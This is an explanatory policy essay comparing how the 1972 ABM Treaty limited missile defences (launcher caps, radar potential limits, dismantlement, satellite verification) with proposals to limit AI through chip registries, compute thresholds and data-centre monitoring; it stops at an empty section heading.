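# How anti-ballistic missile systems and AI capabilities differ as things to be restrained

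## What the ABM Treaty limited, and what a limit on AI would have to limit

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against each other's long-range nuclear missiles. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972, and it remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2002. The systems it limited consisted of large radars, fixed launchers and interceptor missiles, which satellites could see and count. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that is mostly commercial, easy to copy and constantly improved. Whether the treaty's methods could restrain AI depends on whether AI has features similar to those the methods relied on.

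For AI, the limits to compare with the treaty are mostly proposals. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Neither measure includes verification or enforcement, so *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) does not count them as arms control.

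### Missile defence in 1972

An ABM system had four working parts: a long-range radar, a guidance radar, launchers, and the interceptor missiles they held. The long-range radar detected incoming warheads. The guidance radar, close to the launchers, tracked the warheads and guided the interceptors to destroy them before they landed. In the American system, Safeguard, the long-range radar was the Perimeter Acquisition Radar and the guidance radar was the Missile Site Radar. Both were under construction in 1972 near Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota, to protect silos of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviet system already stood around Moscow to protect the capital. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017), the treaty was important because each side feared the other's defences, which give a rival a reason to build more missiles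 to overwhelm them.

Article II of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) defines an ABM system by its function, which is to stop strategic ballistic missiles, or parts of them, in flight. It adds that such systems "currently" consist of interceptors, launchers and radars. In its letter submitting the treaty to Nixon, the Department of State (1972) explained that the functional definition also covers defences that future technology might make possible with other components. The numerical caps, though, apply to the listed components, which was workable because nobody in 1972 could stop a missile in flight without them.

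### The treaty in outline

The treaty allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each. The areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not merge into a regional or national defence. Each country thus left the other's retaliatory missiles able to get through, according to the summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*. The Soviet Union kept its Moscow system. The United States kept Grand Forks but had to abandon a second complex it had begun near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana.

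A July 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one area each. The United States gave up the right to defend Washington, and the Soviet Union gave up the right to defend a silo field. According to the Department of State, neither country had started building in those places when it signed the treaty, so neither had much hardware to give up.

In December 2001 George W. Bush's administration announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty because it wanted to develop and deploy a new system, the Ground-Based Midcourse Defense. The withdrawal took effect six months later. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts that Donald Trump announced the "Golden Dome for America", a programme to expand air and missile defences, in January 2025, and that New START, which had limited American and Russian strategic nuclear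 forces, expired without a successor in February 2026.

The treaty's mechanisms, by name, were these:

- numerical caps
- confinement to agreed areas
- limits on radars
- bans on certain tests
- bans on whole classes of system
- a ban on transfer to other countries
- monitoring from outside
- consultation
- periodic review
- a right of withdrawal

Each state monitored the other from outside its territory with its own satellites and radars, which the treaty calls national technical means. The parties also set up the Standing Consultative Commission, a US-Soviet body in which either side could raise questions about the other's compliance.

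### What there is to limit in AI

An AI model of the kind now in wide use consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Developers set the weights through training, in which a computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference. Training and inference both take compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

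A common rule of thumb puts the training compute of a standard language model at six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text would then need

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Inference takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a 1,000-token answer from the same model takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Training has used as much compute as thirty billion such answers. Making a leading model is therefore a large industrial undertaking, but the finished model is a file, and running it once takes little compute.

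A rule on AI could apply at several points along this chain. A rule's object of restraint is the thing it limits, and for AI there are at least six candidates.

- Chips are the specialised processors on which training and most inference run. States could cap them, register them or track them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that if the major powers began to record the location of every AI chip, a secret data centre would become much less likely.
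- Data centres are the buildings that house the chips, with their power supply and cooling. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe those used for frontier development (work on the most advanced models) as too large and too hot to hide easily underground.
- Training runs are single episodes of training. A rule could set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a ban or a duty applies. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of such a rule.
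- Weights are the finished product. A rule could require developers to guard them against theft, or forbid them to publish the weights of certain models for anyone to download, which would make those models open-weight.
- Measured capabilities are what a model manages to do in a test, such as copying itself to another machine or breaking into a network.
- Deployments and uses are what people do with a model once they have it. In 2024 the United States and China agreed on the need to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, which restrains a use and leaves the technology alone. A use can also take place inside a laboratory: Hendrycks and Khoja want states to deter fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people.

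An inspector could physically visit the items near the top of this list, but the harm that worries governments comes from those near the bottom. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes the resulting trade-off. A ceiling on training compute is comparatively easy to verify, but AI would keep improving beneath it as developers found better data and algorithms. A limit on capabilities would address the danger directly, but nobody has yet specified levels of capability in a way that a determined party couldn't get around. Finke prefers the more verifiable restriction, with agreed conditions for relaxing it.

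A compute ceiling relies on a proxy, something observable that a rule limits in place of what it is meant to control. The ABM Treaty also used one. Its negotiators worried about radars that could guide interceptors, but a radar built for air defence or air traffic control could also do this if it was powerful enough. So they limited the radar's potential, which is its mean emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres.

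The best-developed AI proposal is structured like the ABM Treaty, which first forbade a nationwide defence and then limited the number of launchers. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that campaigns for a ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the first article forbids states to develop or deploy such AI. Inspectors cannot count an outcome, so the working restrictions in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) apply to the scale of training and to dangerous research. These are less closely tied to superintelligence than launchers were to a nationwide defence.

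### Automated hacking as an example

That step is a long one for AI. One example is the ability to carry out cyber attacks autonomously, which Finke names as a possible object of restraint. Suppose two states agree to ban any model that can break into a well-defended computer network without human help.

The weights of a language model only produce text. In a chat window, a model may correctly explain how a flaw in a web server works but be unable to access any server. If an engineer connects the same model to a program that runs the commands it writes, returns the results, supplies a network scanner and keeps notes of failed attempts, the model may be able to break into a network, even though its weights have not changed.

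A larger inference budget also raises the measured capability of an unchanged model, because it allows more attempts at a task. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 40 per cent in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and above 99 per cent in a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, since a model often fails repeatedly for the same reason, but more attempts still make success more likely.

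Whether a model "can hack networks" depends on the model, its tools, its budget and the target, and on how hard the testers tried. A failed test shows only that one combination of these did not work. A state could honestly report that its model had failed every test, and find a month later that somebody had built better tools that let it pass. An ABM launcher is much easier to check, but American and Soviet negotiators also had to worry that engineers might upgrade air-defence missiles to stop ballistic missiles, so ABM capability did not depend only on the hardware already deployed.

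### What researchers take from nuclear arms control

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) surveys 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. These works cover the early years of a transformative technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

The works largely agree on how AI differs from nuclear weapons. AI is a general-purpose technology, and it is digital and hard to detect. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments led the development of the bomb. It changes faster than institutions do, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced a shared view of the danger. Critics conclude that the analogy is of little use, but Hatz argues that most of its uses do not require the two technologies to be alike. Nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence and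 stability, precedents for ambitious proposals, and warnings such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. This was a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

This is a fair defence of reading nuclear history, but it gives limited help to anyone choosing a mechanism. The disagreements among the works are more useful. Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers whom Hatz reviews, argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones, provided that states concentrate on chips. Girish Sastry and colleagues also favour controlling chips, but warn that chips emit no radiation for a detector to find, and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Both positions depend on the properties of specific objects, such as chips and weights, so a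 general verdict on "the nuclear analogy" would settle neither.

Proposals to model an AI agreement on the ABM Treaty are hard to find. Hatz mentions arms control treaties on intermediate-range missiles, strategic weapons, and chemical and biological arms as sources of lessons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies five security arrangements to inform AI policy, but not the ABM Treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja take their nuclear parallel from mutual assured destruction, and they mention missile defence as an example of the weapons a superintelligence might help a state build.

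Finke comes closest, likening the ABM Treaty to a cap on training compute because the parties to each limit the scale of existing and future technology and give up a possible military advantage. But he calls START, the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons, perhaps the nearest precedent, and he uses the ABM Treaty mainly to examine how states leave an agreement. The case for studying the ABM Treaty closely is that it restrained a whole weapon system, including versions that did not yet exist, with no inspectors on the other side's territory.

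### The form of the comparison

A useful comparison of missile defence and AI starts with a single property of the ABM system and the treaty mechanism that relied on it. For example, the numerical cap relied on each launcher being a separate object that stayed where it was built. The next step is to ask whether AI has the same property or, if not, whether a proxy can replace it. Outsiders must be able to observe the proxy, and it must stay closely tied to the danger for as long as the rule is meant to last. Radar potential met both conditions reasonably well, because an antenna's size is hard to disguise and a radar's performance depends physically on its power and antenna area.

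Each mechanism receives one of three verdicts. It carries over if it would work for AI unchanged. It carries over by proxy if it would work only on some measurable substitute, such as chips or training compute. It fails if AI has neither the property the mechanism relies on nor an adequate substitute. The verdict may differ depending on what is being restrained, so a mechanism that fails for weights may still work for data centres. A verdict that a mechanism carries over does not mean that a treaty using it would last. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty even though the treaty's caps on launchers were still clear and countable.

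## Counting launchers, and counting models, copies and chips

A numerical cap works only if the units it counts meet three conditions. Both sides must be able to tell where one unit ends and the next begins. Making another unit must take enough time and money that a count stays accurate for a while. Units must also be roughly equal in capability, since otherwise a state could stay under the cap while its forces grow stronger. The launcher met these conditions, and the ABM Treaty's negotiators wrote several rules to make sure it continued to.

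### The treaty's caps

Article III of the treaty caps each defended area at 100 launchers and 100 interceptors, and counts only the interceptors "at launch sites". Article IV allows 15 more launchers at test ranges. Article II also covers components that are under construction, under repair or mothballed, so neither country could leave a launcher out of the count by taking it out of service.

The phrase "at launch sites" means an interceptor in a warehouse did not count. Interceptors can be moved and stored indoors, so a limit on every interceptor in the country would have been hard to check. The parties could also replace old interceptors with new ones within the Article III limits, under the *Procedures Governing Replacement, Dismantling or Destruction*. The cap therefore depended mainly on launchers.

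Counting launchers is a good way to count interceptors only if each launcher fires one missile and then takes a long time to reload. Article V therefore banned launchers that could fire more than one interceptor at a time, as well as automatic or semi-automatic systems for rapid reloading. According to the Department of State, the parties also agreed not to develop interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead. Together, these bans limited 100 launchers to roughly 100 shots.

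### Warheads that satellites could not count

The same negotiations, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), also produced a cap on offensive missiles that lacked this protection. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the Interim Agreement of 1972, usually called SALT I, froze the United States at 1,054 ICBM silos and the Soviet Union at 1,618 and capped submarine launch tubes, but set no limit on warheads. Engineers had by then developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target.

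Launchers were no longer equal units, because some missiles carried more warheads than others. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) cites a June 1972 letter from Alexander Haig, deputy to Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger. Haig put the 1,710 American missiles on land and at sea at about 5,900 warheads, or three and a half per missile, against 3,700 Soviet warheads. The United States was therefore well ahead in warheads even though it had fewer launchers. This lead was temporary, because the Soviet Union began to deploy MIRVs in 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year to its ICBM force under the same limit on silos.

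Verification was part of the reason for the gap. American officials assumed that satellites and radars could monitor MIRV flight tests, but counting the warheads on a deployed missile would have required inspecting it, and the Soviet Union refused inspections. Another reason was that Nixon and Kissinger wanted MIRVs. Kieninger's account, which draws on American records, shows that they attached on-site inspection to their proposal for a ban because they expected Moscow to reject it. A ban on testing might have worked if the two countries had agreed on it before either finished its tests. Whether the Soviet Union would have accepted one is unknown, because Nixon did not let his delegation offer it. Gerard Smith, the delegation's leader, had warned in 1969 that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

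### Counting by type

SALT II, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), which never entered into force, counted MIRVed missiles by type, so negotiators no longer had to establish what each missile carried. If a state had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if the state had also tested it with a single warhead. Likewise, once a state had developed and tested a type of launcher for MIRVed missiles, all launchers of that type counted as MIRV launchers, whatever they held.

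Counting launchers made it possible to cap them. SALT II allowed each side 1,200 launchers and air-launched ballistic missiles with MIRVs, of which no more than 820 could be ICBM launchers. A wider limit of 1,320 also included bombers with long-range cruise missiles. In the *Statement of Data on the Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), the United States declared 550 MIRVed launchers on land and 496 on submarines.

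The rule's hardest case was a pair of Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. Iklé described the problem to Kissinger in 1976 in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. The fields had 180 launchers of the type that American analysts associated with the MIRVed SS-19, but some of them held the older SS-11, and the United States had no hard evidence on the mix. Soviet negotiators said that more than half held missiles without MIRVs and asked for special treatment. In the 1979 text they accepted that all 180 would count as MIRVed. If their figure was right and still held, the Soviet Union used more than 90 of its 820 places on missiles that were not MIRVed. A type rule overcounts, so a state has to want the agreement enough to accept this.

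The rule also needed a definition of a type. SALT II treated an ICBM as new if it differed from existing ones in its number of stages or its kind of propellant, or by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight (roughly, the weight of its payload). Any launcher that a state later built or converted for MIRVed missiles had to look different from the outside. The scheme depended on a flight test that no state could skip or easily hide, and on hardware whose dimensions were closely tied to its performance.

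### Candidate units for AI

AI has no unit as convenient to count as the launcher. The table shows what one more of each candidate unit costs, whether two of the same unit are equal, and who could count them.

| Unit | Cost of one more | Are two units equal? | Who could count them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM launcher | A construction project | Roughly, given the bans in Article V | The other country, by satellite |
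| Model | Anything from a few hours' adjustment to a full training run | No | Its developer |
| Copy of the weights | Almost nothing | Yes, exactly | Nobody, once copies leave the developer's control |
| Running instance | Chip time while it runs | Same weights, but different tools and budgets | The operator of the data centre |
| Training run | Anything from hours on one chip to months on many thousands | No | The developer and the data centre |
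| FLOP | A minute fraction of a cent | Nearly, apart from differences in numerical precision | The developer, or a trusted meter |
| Chip | Tens of thousands of dollars for a leading one | Only within one product line | Makers, sellers and inspectors |

"One model" is a poor unit because developers can make new models out of old ones. In an afternoon, an engineer can fine-tune a model, training it a little further on a small set of examples, and the result is formally another model. A limit of ten models per country would count the fine-tuned model the same as one that took a year to develop, and would encourage developers to put every ability into a few very large models.

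Copies of a model, by contrast, are identical, but they cost almost nothing to make. The model with 100 billion weights in the earlier example takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, it can reach another building in under three minutes. Economists call such a good non-rival, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. A state that gives an interceptor away has one fewer, whereas a developer whose weights are stolen still has them and may not notice the theft. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can make more copies, so counting them is meaningless.

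A running copy of a model needs chips, and data-centre operators know which customers use them. But one loaded copy can serve many users at once, and operators start and stop copies as demand changes, so the count varies from minute to minute and depends on the method used. Chip-hours are easier to record. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, that cloud companies already log them for billing. Ansari also cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Researchers obtained that figure when nobody was trying to deceive them, and they have not systematically tested the method against operators who disguise their work.

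Training runs are harder to hide, but their size varies enormously, so a limit on them has to set a size as well as a number. Ansari, drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four ways around such a limit. A developer can fine-tune an existing model with a little compute, or transfer abilities from a large model to a new one, for example by distillation, in which the new model learns to imitate the large one's answers. A developer can also enlarge a model after its initial training, or spend more compute on inference instead of training. Each of these can produce a dangerous model without any single run exceeding the size limit.

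Counting FLOP accounts for differences in size between runs, because it adds up the arithmetic wherever and whenever it takes place. A FLOP limit caps a quantity, as the treaty's limit on radar potential did. The European Union's AI Act already sets extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The example model, at 6 × 10²⁴, would fall below that threshold. Such a threshold goes out of date as methods improve.

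The larger obstacle to a FLOP cap between rivals is that developers report their own figures. Ansari finds no country with an independent technical way to check them. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has counters for its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through its control software. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant meters, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough to be useful.

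### The case for counting chips

A chip is a separate physical object, and making one takes an advanced factory. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at the 14-nanometre generation or better in 2023, and three companies dominated production of advanced logic chips: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. The most advanced plants depend on lithography machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. An inspector counting new chips would therefore have few places to visit, far fewer than the buildings where chips might end up.

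Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, some of whom campaign for a pause in AI development, build on this in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). They propose limits on production, a worldwide registry of chips, and a record of every change of owner. Each chip would receive a unique identity at the factory, and the registry would track it until it is destroyed, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium and plutonium. Ansari rates a registry as achievable in the near term.

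A registry entry is useful only if it gives the chip's true location. One way to check this uses the speed of light. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is no more than 300 kilometres from the server. Using several servers can narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than a million dollars to set up and run for several years. The method cannot locate a chip that its owner has disconnected.

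Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, uses the history of nuclear arms control to make the case for counting chips. The strongest verification system in each main family of nuclear treaties has had no known major failure. States accepted considerable intrusion to achieve this, including disclosing where they based their nuclear weapons. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting AI data centres would be no higher than what states already accept for nuclear energy. His conclusion depends on further development of inspection methods that protect commercial and military secrets, and it covers only training on large numbers of specialised chips.

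### Smuggling, old stock and unequal chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but these controls do not themselves give officials a way to verify who uses a chip after its sale. Ansari cites Belfield's judgement that the controls have been "mostly successful", while also noting documented cases of buyers re-exporting chips through third countries. Researchers have used customs data to identify suspicious trade routes, which can help investigators decide where to look but does not locate individual chips.

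Chips already in use are a separate difficulty, because a registry that records chips as they leave the factory has to rely on owners to declare older ones. Baker's history describes a similar weakness in an early system for checking that states did not divert nuclear material. That system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and governments strengthened it after Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. In its first years, a chip registry would resemble that early system more than the later ones with clean records.

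An incomplete chip count matters more when the ceiling on training compute is low. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, which is in the range of an H100. Training the example model, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would then take about 174,000 chip-days, so 10,000 hidden chips could finish it in seventeen days. The same chips would need more than nine months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If a registry were meant to cover a million chips, missing those 10,000 would be an error of 1 per cent. The same percentage error in a count of 100 ABM launchers would be one launcher, which would hardly have changed the strategic balance. A chip count therefore has to be more accurate than a launcher count if it supports a low ceiling on training, but can be less accurate if the ceiling is high.

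The calculation also shows that a limit on chips restricts the speed of training. A state with a tenth of the chips can do the same training in ten times as long, provided the chips have enough memory and fast enough connections. Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish FLOP, the total work in a training run, from FLOPS, the work a machine can do each second. A chip cap limits FLOPS and the number of instances of a finished model that can run at once. It doesn't prevent someone from running a single instance on a few chips, which may be enough for a network intrusion.

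Counting every chip as one would repeat the mistake of SALT I, because a state could replace each old chip with a much faster one and stay within the limit. The remedy is to weight each chip by its performance and limit the total. American export rules already use performance to decide which chips need a licence. But the weighting would need regular revision, since useful performance also depends on memory and on the speed of the connections between chips, which Al Ramiah and colleagues consider too complicated to use as the main trigger for a limit. Fast connections may also matter less in future. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The largest of these is a tenth the size of the example model, but this suggests that a limit on large clusters would not catch all training.

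Numerical caps can therefore be applied to AI by proxy, as limits on total chip performance. Verifying those limits would require inspectors and a registry, whereas the ABM Treaty needed only satellites. Numerical caps do not work for models or copies of weights. A cap on FLOP could become a better proxy because it is closer to what developers do with the chips, but somebody would first have to build meters that a rival state would trust. Even limits on chips depend on production staying concentrated among a few producers, and Ansari warns that this concentration may not last until the more ambitious hardware is ready.

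### A type rule for models

A type rule like SALT II's could address a difficulty in the automated-hacking example, where a state honestly reported that its model had failed every test and then somebody built better tools. Under such a rule, if any tester, with any tools and any budget, got a model to break into a well-defended network, every copy of that model would count as able to do so. This reasoning is sounder for exact copies of a model than it was for missiles, because the copies have identical weights, while a launcher at Derazhnya might have held either of two missiles.

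Modified versions of a model are harder to identify than exact copies. A program can recognise exact copies of a file by computing a short fingerprint called a hash, but changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. A test like SALT II's 5 per cent margin would not work either. Rounding every weight to fewer digits, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run, changes almost all the numbers but leaves the model's behaviour nearly the same. Brief fine-tuning can remove a model's refusal to help with attacks while barely changing the weights. A distilled model, which is trained on another model's outputs, may share no weights with that model.

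A rule on derivatives would therefore have to track which model a derivative came from and whose answers it was trained on. Developers hold those records, and a dishonest developer could claim to have trained its model from scratch. Researchers have proposed that developers save snapshots of the weights during training, so that an inspector could rerun parts of the training and check whether the results match. Ansari describes this method as being at the research stage.

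A capability test is also a weaker trigger than a missile test. The United States and the Soviet Union could watch each other's missile tests, and neither would have relied on MIRVs it had never flown. A capability test takes place inside a building, and a developer that does not want a model to count can skip the test. The EU's AI Act addresses this by presuming that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities". This is a type rule based on the amount of training compute instead of a flight test. A developer can't skip the training, but it can still misreport the amount or use one of the four ways round a limit.

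A type rule of this kind can be applied to AI models by using a proxy, to decide which models fall under a duty such as secure storage or a ban on release. It would not make a cap on dangerous models possible, because sorting models into classes doesn't show how many copies exist. SALT II's rule sorted launchers into two classes, and the parties could count each class because they could already count launchers.

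### Dismantling a launcher and deleting a file

If a cap is lower than what a state already has, the state must get rid of the excess and show that it has done so. Article VIII of the ABM Treaty required the parties to dismantle excess or prohibited components under agreed procedures. The clearest example was the American complex near Malmstrom. In April 1974, nearly two years after the treaty was signed, *National Security Decision Memorandum 252* (1974) still instructed the American commissioner to work towards agreed procedures.

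The *Protocol on Procedures Governing Replacement, Dismantling or Destruction, and Notification Thereof* required dismantled components to be unusable for missile defence. The other side had to be able to use national technical means to detect any attempt to reactivate them. Reactivating a component also could not be much faster than building a new one, so a state gained little by keeping the remains.

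The *Procedures Governing Dismantling or Destruction, and Notification Thereof, for ABM Systems* required the owner of an excess silo at a test range to dismantle or destroy the structures above ground and the top of the silo, and to remove the launch rails. The owner could fill the hole with earth only after six months. At Malmstrom, workers had to cut off the metal reinforcing rods on the radar buildings and wait six months before covering any building whose walls had been started. The delay gave Soviet satellites time to photograph the work.

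American analysts could follow similar work on the Soviet side in detail. The CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* covers older ICBM launchers that the Soviet Union had to dismantle by early October 1976. The analysts judged at least 39 of the 67 launchers fully dismantled. Work on another 20 was essentially complete, but some equipment remained at the sites.

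Deleting weights can make one copy unusable, but it meets neither of the other conditions. Outsiders cannot detect a state restoring a file from a hidden drive. Restoring the example model over a fast connection takes under three minutes, whereas training it again on 10,000 chips takes seventeen days. An inspector can check that a disk holds the right weights and watch an engineer erase it. This proves that the state destroyed that copy, but examining the disks a state chooses to present cannot prove that no other copy exists.

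Models that do not yet exist may be an exception. Ansari describes a proposed "guarantee processor", a second chip in a sealed case that would encrypt everything leaving the AI chip and wipe its secret keys if anyone opened the case. If a model's weights had never left such hardware unencrypted since the start of training, destroying the keys would make every copy unreadable at once. This would not work for weights already on ordinary machines. The proposal's designers believe that some version is feasible but that high physical security could take several years.

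Chips are much closer to launchers in this respect. A shredded chip is unusable, and its owner can replace it no faster than a factory can make another. But a satellite cannot see a chip inside a building, so an inspector would have to attend the destruction and match each serial number to the registry. Verified dismantlement therefore works for chips, as a proxy for limiting AI capabilities, but not for model weights. A state that destroyed half its chips under inspection would train its next model more slowly, but it could keep every model it had already trained.

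## Seeing radars from outside, and seeing data centres

The ABM Treaty had no inspectors. Baker recounts that the Soviet Union rejected proposals for inspections because it feared espionage, so each country had to rely on what it could observe from outside the other's territory. Without inspections, limits on launchers alone would have given little security, because a state that decided to break the treaty could build more launchers fairly quickly. The negotiators therefore wrote their most detailed rules for radars.

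### Why radars mattered most

Large ABM radars were hard to hide. The Perimeter Acquisition Radar in North Dakota occupied a concrete building about ten storeys high, with its antenna in one sloping wall. Such a radar took years to build, much of the work happened in the open, and the radar could not be moved afterwards. Interceptors are much easier to hide, but they are useless without a radar to guide them.

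Radars were the slowest part of a nationwide defence to build. A state that already had them could add launchers and interceptors fairly quickly, but a state that had to build them first would need years, which would give its rival time to respond. Article I of the treaty therefore forbids a "base" for a nationwide defence as well as the defence itself. The Department of State explained that this covers radars that a state deploys for other purposes if they are also capable of missile defence.

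The treaty distinguishes between mechanical-scan radars, which turn their antennas to aim their beams, and phased-array radars, which have fixed antennas with many small elements and steer their beams electronically. A phased-array radar can therefore switch between targets almost instantly. This makes phased arrays much better suited to missile defence, and the treaty's strictest radar rules apply to them. According to FAS, the two sides needed long and complex technical negotiations to agree on the number and characteristics of the radars each could have.

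### The rules on radars

Apart from those at test ranges, ABM radars were allowed only inside the agreed deployment areas. Each area was a circle with a radius of 150 kilometres, covering about 70,000 square kilometres, or roughly 0.3 per cent of the Soviet Union. A new ABM radar anywhere else was a violation, so an analyst who found one did not need to count the rest.

The treaty restricted where radars could be placed around the capital, but not their number or power. A country could put its ABM radars in up to six complexes, each a circle no more than three kilometres across. The Soviet Union could also keep the older mechanical-scan radars that were already working around Moscow.

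Within the missile field's area, a country could put its radars anywhere, but the treaty limited their number and power. It allowed two large phased-array radars, comparable in potential to the two the United States was building near Grand Forks, and eighteen smaller ones. Each of the eighteen had to have less potential than the weaker of the American pair, the Missile Site Radar, which the parties agreed to rate at three million watt-square-metres.

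Early-warning radars detect a missile attack but do not guide interceptors. Both countries wanted to keep building them, yet a powerful one in the wrong place could help defend the interior. Article VI therefore allowed new ones only along the edge of a country's own territory, facing outward. A radar in that position can detect approaching missiles, but it cannot track warheads once they have passed over it on their way to a city or a silo field. Early-warning radars that already existed were exempt.

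Finally, the parties agreed on a general limit for phased-array radars. A radar's mean power multiplied by its antenna area could not exceed three million watt-square-metres unless another article allowed it. A radar with an antenna of 100 square metres, for example, would reach the limit at a mean power of 30 kilowatts. Photographs showed the size of the antenna, and receivers outside the country could pick up the radar's signals and help analysts estimate its power.

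The general limit exempted radars that track objects in space or help to verify agreements. This exemption was a weak point because it depended on a radar's purpose, which its owner could misrepresent. The Soviet Union claimed that its large radar near Krasnoyarsk was for tracking objects in space. But American satellites had photographed it far inland, where the siting rule forbade early-warning radars, and the Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989.

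### Article XII

The treaty's whole system of verification is in the three paragraphs of Article XII. Under the first, each country will use its national technical means to check compliance, in keeping with international law. The second forbids interfering with the other country's means, for example by disabling a satellite in orbit. The third forbids deliberate concealment that would impede this monitoring.

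The ban on concealment did not require a country to change its current practices in construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul. A factory that had always assembled missiles under a roof could continue to do so, but putting a new canopy over a radar site to hide it from satellites would have been a violation. This exception did little to weaken the ban for radars, because a radar's antenna needs an open view of the sky and builders could not easily put up a ten-storey building unseen.

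Article XII thus legally protected observations that each country could already make. It worked because a large radar was visible during construction and in use, and because analysts could infer a good deal about its function from its appearance.

### Data centres seen from above

Large AI data centres are also easy to find, and the research institute Epoch AI maintains a public database of them. According to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the cooling equipment makes a large site conspicuous. Nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat, and big chillers or cooling towers have to remove it. Analysts can estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment, and then its number of chips from the power.

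The largest data centres use power on the scale of heavy industry. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* covers 96 of them, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts for computing equipment, and estimates that cooling and other overheads make their total power 20 to 50 per cent higher. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a typical nuclear reactor.

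Data centres also take so long to build that a satellite can photograph the work many times. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports times from just over a year to about 3.6 years.

Large radars and large data centres differ most in how indispensable they are. A missile defence could not work without its large radars. Training a leading model takes a great many chips, but they don't all have to be in one building, and a finished model can run on a few chips.

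Epoch AI's success in finding data centres does not show that satellites could find one that a government wanted to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search that begins with news, satellite images and earlier research, then draws on permits and company disclosures where they exist. A government would not publish such documents for a secret site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI's public methodology does not explain in detail how to analyse the images.

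*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to detect violations, cites a classifier built by Clymer that failed to recognise four data centres, all with a power capacity below 10 megawatts. The smallest was apparently a small university cluster. A site with 10,000 H100-class chips gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, so satellites may start to miss data centres at around that size. However, four misses are too few to set a precise limit, and none of the sites was disguised.

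### A worked example

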